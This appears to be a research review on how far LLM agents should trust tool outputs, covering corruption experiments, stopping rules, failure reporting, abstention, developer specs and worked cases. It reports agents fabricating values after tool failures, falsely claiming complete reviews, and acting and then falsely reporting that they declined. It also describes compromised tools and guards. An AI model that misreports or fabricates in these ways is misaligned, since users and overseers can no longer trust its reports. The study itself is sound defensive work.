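| **Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA** | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA** | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
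| **GPT-4o, HotpotQA** | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER** | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, calculator** | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

GPT-4o could answer the most questions without searching, so a bad search tool could lower its accuracy the most. Llama could answer almost none without evidence, so even a very poor tool helped.

Agents given wrong evidence could score low without believing a false claim, because the paragraphs came from the wrong pages and often didn't answer the question at all. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its 8 steps on average, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. But paragraphs on related subjects were nearly as harmful, and Qwen scored 9.5 with them on HotpotQA. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen recovered to 39.1.

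Zhang and colleagues then tried a check that repeats each query. The software drew two results independently and compared their words. If the results overlapped enough, the agent received one, and otherwise it received a message that there were no results. The changes in F1 were:

| Model | 30% of results corrupted | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

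Their explanation for the small gains is that an agent that rejects a result falls back on its own knowledge, which was worth 22.3 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Llama. Missed errors can't be the cause in the Qwen runs, because the check never let a corrupted result through.

However, false alarms may explain part of it. Two results agreed only if both were correct, so the check discarded a correct result whenever the other one was corrupted. At 70% corruption, about 30% of results should have been correct, but the check accepted only 8%, so it rejected most of the correct results. A check with fewer false alarms might have helped Llama, which needed those results most. The check would also have accepted wrong results if the tool had repeated its errors, as the faulty calculator in the same study did, because the two results would have matched.

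To test the fallback explanation within one model, Zhang and colleagues divided the HotpotQA questions into those Qwen could answer by itself and those it couldn't. They did this in four ways and tested each at three levels of corruption, for 12 comparisons. In all 12, the check helped on the questions Qwen could answer by itself. On the others, it lowered success in 11 comparisons and made no difference in one. Most of the losses were small, and only one was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers call the evidence directional, and the results did not consistently meet the stricter threshold they had set in advance.

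The most striking gain, 50 points on questions Qwen could answer, is partly built into the comparison. The questions were divided using the no-evidence condition, and rejecting a result puts the agent in nearly the same condition. The general argument doesn't depend on these data, since an agent can't benefit from a fallback that gives wrong answers, but it is uncertain how much of the difference between Qwen and Llama this explains.

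### Another source, and when to stop asking

An agent that knows little about the subject itself can try another source. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes a customer service agent that failed to find a customer by name and postal code because the tool returned a malformed response. The agent immediately transferred the customer to a person, although it could have searched by email address.

Retrying is riskier when a tool takes an action than when it only returns information. A payment tool may make the payment and then report a timeout, so a second call would pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that the software first check whether the action has already happened, and retry only if it hasn't.

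One useless result doesn't show that a source is broken. Suppose 10% of sources are broken and always return useless text, while a working source does so 30% of the time. After one useless result, the probability that the source is broken is 27%. It rises to 80% after three and 98% after five. An agent should therefore become more willing to abandon a source as useless results accumulate.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* and found that most don't behave this way. Their search tool returned irrelevant paragraphs, and after each result they asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models whose judgments they recorded called the failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions.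 On the rest, they searched until they ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped more readily, but still used up its steps on 45% of such questions.

The researchers tried several changes to the prompt:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but it often stopped before a recovering source had returned anything useful.
- A stated limit of eight actions made the smaller models answer on the last one. When the limit was sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth.
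- A written rule to stop after five useless results had only a partial effect on two of the four open models, and the other two stopped regardless of the evidence.

Enforcing the rule in software worked. After five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over working, failing and recovering sources. Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent that had based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without help, improved from 40% to 51% when the source never recovered. The threshold suits these tests, where any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the agent may give up too soon.

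A backup search tool didn't solve the problem for every model either. When the main tool failed throughout, the two Qwen3 models switched to the backup after the first useless result. Llama 3.1 8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

### Telling the user

An agent that recovers from a wrong tool output can still leave the user unaware that the tool is faulty. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one important tool output in each, and let the agent continue with working tools. It did this in 3,175 runs with three models. The final answer was still correct in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, but in about 63% of those correct runs (54.8% of all judged runs), the agent never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed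 when evidence was missing or clearly irrelevant, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

The recovery rate is high partly because the agent had already answered every question correctly and only one output was wrong. An agent may also have reached the right answer from later evidence without noticing the error. In that case it is honest even though it doesn't report the error, but nobody learns that the tool needs repair. Failing to warn the user is worse when the agent adopts the error, and agents gave a warning in only 4.2% of those cases in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

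Some agents also make things up when a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this to around a tenth. But the rate depended mostly on whether the tool signaled its failure, so the sentence may help much less with a silent error, which the agent has to detect first.

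*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) proposes four fields for a report: the status of the task, the evidence, the limitation and the next action. For the calculator that returns 21, the agent could write that it has an answer of 25, that it worked this out by hand, that the calculator gave a different result, and that the user should test the calculator before relying on its other results.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents state what they checked and where, separately from how confident they are. It cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

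### Declining to answer or act

If no source is good enough, the agent can decline to answer. In the study of failing search tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, or 40%, when it had to answer after five useless results. The scoring counted an unanswered question as a failure, so a guess could only help. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, guessing at 40% accuracy is better than declining only when a wrong answer loses less than two thirds of a point, and in medicine or finance the appropriate penalty may be far larger.

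Access to a search tool can make models worse at declining to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but lowered abstention accuracy on unanswerable ones by 12.8%, as the models kept looking for evidence that didn't exist.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that can take actions decline tasks when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should complete one version and decline the other. An agent gets credit only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

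The agents did better when a tool failed (about 56%, averaging the published scores) than when sources disagreed (about 28%). In one example of disagreement, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law. The file's own data gives the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and ask. When a problem emerged during the task and the agent failed to decline, it had already seen the warning sign in a tool output 74% of the time.

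Agents that should have declined did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but stopped without a clear explanation, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% they carried out the action and then falsely reported declining. Some mistakes came from checking too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, several models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

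## Which default agents should have

An agent needs a default level of trust in its tools for when no one has told it how reliable they are. A user who asks for the name of the finance minister is unlikely to mention the search engine's reliability, and the developer may not have mentioned it either. The agent could believe tool outputs unless told otherwise, or doubt them until something confirms them. It could trust some kinds of tools more than others, or go by what the user or developer seems to want. Developers could also leave the problem to checks in the software around the model.

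### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two major developers have published documents on how their models should behave. Both cover tool outputs, but readers can easily mistake a rule about following instructions in those outputs for a rule about trusting the information in them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from them. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the version updated in January 2026 is a bet on teaching models to reason about values and judgment, not just to follow guardrails.

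Under the constitution, Claude should use good judgment when evaluating "conversational inputs", which include tool results, search results and shared documents. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

Under the constitution, Claude should treat any instructions inside a tool result as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. The same applies to reports from subagents, which are copies of Claude that work on part of a task. Anthropic gives no separate guidance in the constitution on how much to trust these reports, so the general request for good judgment applies.

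OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by their source, in an order it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers and then users. Tool messages come last, in a class called "No Authority" that also contains the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore instructions in a tool output unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

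The chain of command in the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, which doesn't help a model decide whether to believe a calculator. If the calculator returns 21 and the model has already worked out 25, both numbers come from messages with no authority. The *Model Spec* does list tool outputs among the content that the model should ignore by default, but only as part of a procedure for finding out which instructions apply. Searching would be pointless if the model also ignored the facts in its search results.

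In the same edition, OpenAI discusses factual mistakes, such as an incorrect medication dosage. It recommends avoiding errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. That advice would cover a wrong dosage from a tool, but the passage doesn't specify how much to trust tools.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August and October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention tool outputs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October revision, which reorganizes the guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, meaning to what people want rather than to a document or a tool output. CNA's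 *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new framework also calls for models to be transparent about what they know and don't know.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

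Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Finding a model's actual default therefore requires experiments, such as those in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 adopted about half of the false search answers.

### Believe tools unless told otherwise

The case for deference has three premises:

1. On the questions that agents use tools for, the tools are right more often than the model's memory.
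2. The model's memory goes out of date, and the model may have no way of noticing.
3. A user can trace an answer to a source, but not to the model's weights.

The first premise leads to the rule r > q, and the second explains why q may be lower than the model thinks. The third doesn't depend on which source is more accurate. For example, an accountant may prefer figures with page numbers even if a few more of them are wrong, because she can look up the page and correct the figure.

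The first premise is about averages, but the agent has to deal with individual outputs. A search engine that is right 99% of the time is still wrong when it names "11" as the German chancellor. Someone who favors deference can allow exceptions for absurd outputs like this one. But then they are telling the agent to reject outputs that look very suspicious, and they disagree with a skeptic only about how suspicious an output has to look.

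That depends on how well the agent can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Suppose a search engine is wrong 1% of the time, and accepting a wrong result is as bad as rejecting a correct one. Agents' sensitivity (d′) in the search experiments appeared to be about 0.9. At that sensitivity, the best cutoff given by the formula is so high that the agent would catch practically no wrong results. An agent with a sensitivity of 3 should catch about half of them and reject only about 1 in 800 correct results. The case for deference therefore rests partly on current agents' poor judgment, and it will weaken if their judgment improves.

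### Doubt tools until something confirms them

The argument for suspicion is that tools can return wrong outputs without any sign of error, and that someone who controls a tool could make it behave well until an important moment. If so, the absence of warning signs is no evidence that an output is right, and the agent should confirm the output before relying on it.

In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied compromised tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out. They built pairs of cases from 1,753 tasks in five existing collections. Each pair has one case where the agent is about to take a harmful action and a matched safe control, where the task and tool look nearly the same but a missing safeguard has been restored, so the action is safe. Two people checked the pairs and agreed on whether to keep or reject 94.7% of them. The benchmark contains 1,970 episodes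 with matched safe controls.

The agent tries the tool three times before a guard accepts or rejects the final action. With only one or two tries, guards could hardly tell harmful cases from safe ones. The test also includes matched controls, which are safe versions of the same actions, so a guard can't do well by rejecting every action of a certain type.

The scoring penalizes both errors. If A is the percentage of harmful actions that the guard accepts and R is the percentage of safe actions that it rejects, then

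score = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R).

A guard that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything, even though its R is 100. This is a useful correction to tests that contain only bad outputs, but the score is harsh on guards between these extremes. A guard that stops half of the harmful actions and never rejects a safe one also scores zero, although it is clearly better than no guard.

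Yan and colleagues' guard is a separate program that wraps around the agent. It summarizes how the tool behaved during the three tries, including mismatched results, changed identifiers and warnings. A trained language model reads the summary and the proposed action, and labels the action as low or high risk. The best version, based on Mistral 7B, accepted 4.2% of harmful actions and rejected 5.0% of safe ones, for an average score of 84.2. The score ranged from 60.8 to 100 across five splits of the data, and fell to 56.9 on cases unlike those in training. Language models that judged the risk without this training scored very badly.

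These results are evidence against the premise that hostile tools leave no signal. No single message had to look suspicious, but the record of several calls contained enough information to separate most harmful actions from safe ones. If there were no signal, suspicion couldn't help the agent choose which outputs to reject, and the agent could only accept them all, reject them all or get an outside check.

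How useful the guard would be depends on how common harmful actions are. If 1% of actions are harmful, then out of 10,000 actions the guard would stop about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and reject 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Using the guard would then be better than accepting every action if allowing a harmful action is more than about 5 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If only 0.1% are harmful, allowing one has to be more than about 52 times as bad. That may well be true for a payment or a deletion, but it probably isn't for looking up a restaurant.

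At the other extreme, harmful actions can be so bad that rejecting every action is better than using the guard, which still lets some harmful ones through. If 1% of actions are harmful, this happens once allowing a harmful action is more than about 2,200 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. This estimate uses the guard's error rates on familiar cases, which favors the guard.

Another objection to blanket suspicion is that an agent usually needs one tool to confirm what another returned. If it must confirm every output, it must confirm the second tool's output too, and never reaches an answer. However, two sources that rarely make the same mistake are strong evidence when they agree, even if both are fallible. Relying on such agreement still means trusting some combinations of outputs without further proof, and the agent has to judge how independent the sources are. A default of suspicion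 is therefore easiest to defend for a few actions with serious consequences, where checking a second source is worth the extra work.

### Trust some tools more than others

Fault rates differ between tools, and an agent usually knows which kind of tool it has called, so it can start by trusting a calculator more than an anonymous web page. Suppose a calculator is wrong once in 10,000 calls and a web forum is wrong one time in five. If trusting a wrong output is as bad as doubting a right one, and d′ is 2, the best criterion is 4.6 for the calculator and 0.7 for the forum, so a single setting can't suit both.

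Of the five defaults, this is the only one that Anthropic states about the reliability of tool outputs, using programming tools and low-quality websites as its example. Because it makes an exception for clear evidence of a fault, a tool's good reputation isn't always enough reason to trust its output.

A tool's reputation can mislead because it may cover only part of the question. A code interpreter hardly ever runs a program incorrectly, but the program may be wrong. A newspaper may be reliable on election results and unreliable on medicine. A compromised tool can also start by building a good reputation, as in the cases in *Trust No Tool*. These problems call for finer grades, such as one for the interpreter's arithmetic and another for the program's logic. Finer grades are harder to estimate, especially for a tool the agent has never used.

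Current models may not act on graded trust, since naming the source of a false search result barely changed how often they adopted it. Even if a company writes graded trust into a document, the model still has to learn to apply it.

Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable than a rule and harder to evaluate. It says clear rules make the most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation. The company doesn't apply these criteria to trust in tools, but all three could hold for an agent that makes payments through an unfamiliar service. A firm rule to confirm the payment details might be better than judgment there, even if judgment works well for ordinary searches.

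### Let the instruction decide

If a document says the Olympics are held on Mars and a user asks where they are held, the right answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. No fixed level of trust can therefore suit every user. Only the user knows which they want, so the agent should follow the user's instruction.

In intent-guided decoding, Jin and colleagues set the starting probability of trusting the text at 0.9 when the user wants an answer strictly from the text, and at 0.3 when the user wants the truth. These starting odds differ by a factor of 21, before the method considers how confident the model is in either answer.

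The published norms leave room for this approach. Anthropic lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, adjust the model's default behavior within Anthropic's policies. OpenAI lets context alone override some defaults. In its example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Neither passage is about whether to believe tool outputs, but a company that sells a contract-reading service could reasonably use these powers to require answers based only on the contract.

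Many users give no instruction about trust, so the agent still needs a default. It can rely partly on the wording of the question, which often hints at what the user wants. A user who asks "What does the report give as the population?" wants the report's figure, while one who asks "How many people live there?" wants the real one.

An instruction can set the agent's goal, but it can't change the facts. A user can decide to accept the date written in a contract even if it is wrong. But if a calculator returns 21 for (2 + 3) × 5, telling the agent to trust it doesn't make the answer right. The user may also know less than the agent about how often the tool fails, and an operator that owns the tool has a commercial reason to overstate its reliability. So instructions should determine what counts as a correct answer and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but the agent still has to estimate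 r and q from evidence.

### Put the checks in the software

The main reasons for putting validation outside the agent are that agents often fail to notice silent errors, software runs the same check every time, and developers can test that software separately from the model. Instructing agents to verify helps somewhat, but agents with that instruction still adopted about 70% of false search results.

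TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions. It also recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations, and logging tool calls and authorization decisions.

Most of these measures address whether an action is permitted, not whether the information behind it is correct. Suppose an agent is authorized to pay invoices, and a document reader misreads a $2,100 bill as $21,000. The authorization check would still let the payment through. A person approving the payment could catch the mistake, but only if they see the original invoice and not just the amount the agent reports.

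Other software can check the content of tool outputs, for example by flagging a negative age or a revenue figure whose store name doesn't match the source table. The guard in *Trust No Tool* learns to recognize suspicious records. But a rule about negative ages can't check whether a search result names the right minister, and a learned guard flags some good records and misses some bad ones.

Someone therefore still has to decide how much suspicion is enough to block an output. Putting that decision in software makes the cutoff visible. A developer can measure the guard's false alarms, change the cutoff without retraining the model, and use a stricter one for payments than for searches.

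A guard can also work alongside a careful agent. If the guard misses 10% of wrong outputs and the agent independently misses 50%, 5% get past both. If the agent catches only errors that the guard also catches, 10% still get past. A developer should test them together before concluding that using both is safer than using one.

### A search result with an unfamiliar name

Suppose a user asks who a country's finance minister is. The agent remembers one name from training, and a search result gives another that it has never seen. Either the office has changed hands and the search is right, or it hasn't and the search is wrong. (Both names could also be wrong.)

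Whether the new name is right depends mostly on how likely it is that the office has changed hands since the model's training and how often the search is wrong. If there is a 30% chance of a change and the search is wrong 1% of the time, the new name is right about 97% of the time. If there is a 5% chance of a change and the search is wrong 10% of the time, the new name is right about 31% of the time and the old one about 66%. Both calculations assume that a wrong search result never repeats the old name.

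An unfamiliar name is weak evidence that the result is wrong, because a new minister may have been little known when the training data ended. It would be stronger evidence for an office that only famous people hold. Memory is also unreliable for facts that change fast, so an agent that rejects the result should search again before giving the old name. The government's own website would be a good second source, but a page that copied the first one would add almost no evidence.

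An agent that defers to tool outputs by default gets the right answer in the first calculation and the wrong one in the second. An agent with graded trust does better if it can tell an official page from a poor one. An agent that is suspicious by default searches again, which takes a few seconds and is worth it in the doubtful case. The user's instruction matters if they asked for the minister named in a particular article.

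People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about how bad each error is. For a quiz answer, an outdated name and a false new name are about equally bad. A news service might consider it much worse to report falsely that a minister has lost office than to give an outdated name, because the false report could move markets or damage a reputation. It would want confirmation even when the fault rate is low, while a user who needs a name for a letter might not want to wait.

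### An implausible number from a code interpreter

An agent writes a program to calculate the average pay of 200 employees. It expects about $60,000, but the interpreter returns $410,000. The interpreter has almost certainly run the program correctly, but the program may have read the wrong column, or the file may contain a typo. The number could also be right, if 199 employees earn $60,000 and one executive earns about $70 million.

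The relevant fault rate is therefore that of the whole calculation, not just the interpreter. Suppose 5% of the agent's programs or input files contain a mistake, and 40% of the resulting wrong numbers look implausible, as do 1% of correct numbers. An implausible number is then wrong about 68% of the time, so the agent should investigate it rather than discard it.

The agent can check the $410,000 figure by reading the code, printing the highest salaries or calculating the median. These checks take little effort and could show whether the number is right. Running the same program again won't help, because it will return the same result. Replacing $410,000 with the expected $60,000 would be the worst response, since the agent has no calculation to support the lower figure.

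Anthropic's example of trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault fits this case only in part. The implausible number is evidence that something is wrong, but the fault is more likely in the agent's own code than in the tool. Software could enforce the check by flagging any average far outside the expected range. It should not block the number, because that would hide the executive's $70 million from a user who may be looking for it.

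The fallback is better for simple arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ran a version of their code interpreter test with larger, more conspicuous errors, changing results by factors of about 2 to 101. On average, the 14 models adopted 24.5% of these wrong numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 0.7% and GPT-5.4 nano 54.7%, although both solved about 94% of the problems without a tool. Deference was clearly the worse policy for GPT-5.4 nano here, because the interpreter was faulty and the model could usually have solved the problem itself.

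An agent that analyzes research data should check some results that look normal, as well as surprising ones. If it checks only surprising results, it misses mistakes that produce the expected number and sometimes wrongly changes unexpected results. Over many analyses, its results would drift toward what it expected.

The dispute in this case is mostly about facts, but values matter when the agent decides how much time to spend and what to tell the user. One user may want only a number, while another may also want to know that the first result looked wrong and how the agent changed the program, even if the answer is longer.

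### An imaging tool that contradicts a clear reading

Suppose an agent reads a chest image and sees what seems clearly to be a collapsed lung, but an imaging tool reports that the lungs are normal. How much that apparent clarity should count depends on how often the agent is right about images that seem clear to it, which nobody can learn from the reading itself. Sticking to an answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate either. In the small audit by Roy and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 mostly gave the same answer whether the tool reported a true finding or a false one.

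Suppose the tool is right on 90% of such images, the agent is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the tool is right about 69% of the time. If all errors were equally bad, the agent should follow the tool.

But the errors aren't equally bad. Let an unnecessary follow-up scan cost 1 unit and a missed collapse cost 50. The expected losses depend on which source sees the collapse:

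| Disagreement | Follow the tool | Follow the agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool reports normal, agent sees a collapse** | 15.4 | 0.7 |
| **Tool reports a collapse, agent sees none** | 0.3 | 34.6 |

In the first row the agent should overrule a tool that is usually better than it is, and in the second it should follow the tool. Both choices lead to a follow-up scan. A general default of believing or doubting the tool would get one of the two rows badly wrong. (A real calculation would need separate accuracy figures for each kind of finding. If collapses are rare, a report of one is more likely to be a false alarm.)

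If a radiologist can look at the image at once, asking one may be a better fallback than another scan, since it may cost less and settle the question more reliably. If the nearest radiologist is hours away, waiting could be the most harmful option. The hospital can set up its software to send any disagreement about a collapsed lung to a person, whichever source reported the collapse.

The figure of 50 is partly a value judgment, since it compares a missed illness with the expense, anxiety and radiation of an unnecessary scan. A patient and a hospital with few scanners might choose very different figures. In the first row, both would still choose a scan if they considered a missed collapse more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Their disagreement would matter for milder conditions, where the two harms are closer in severity.

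They could also disagree about who should decide. Even if the agent and the tool together made fewer mistakes than a radiologist, some patients would still want a doctor to settle the disagreement, because a doctor can explain the decision and answer for it. Others would prefer the method with the fewest mistakes. Better measurements of the tool's fault rate would not resolve that dispute.
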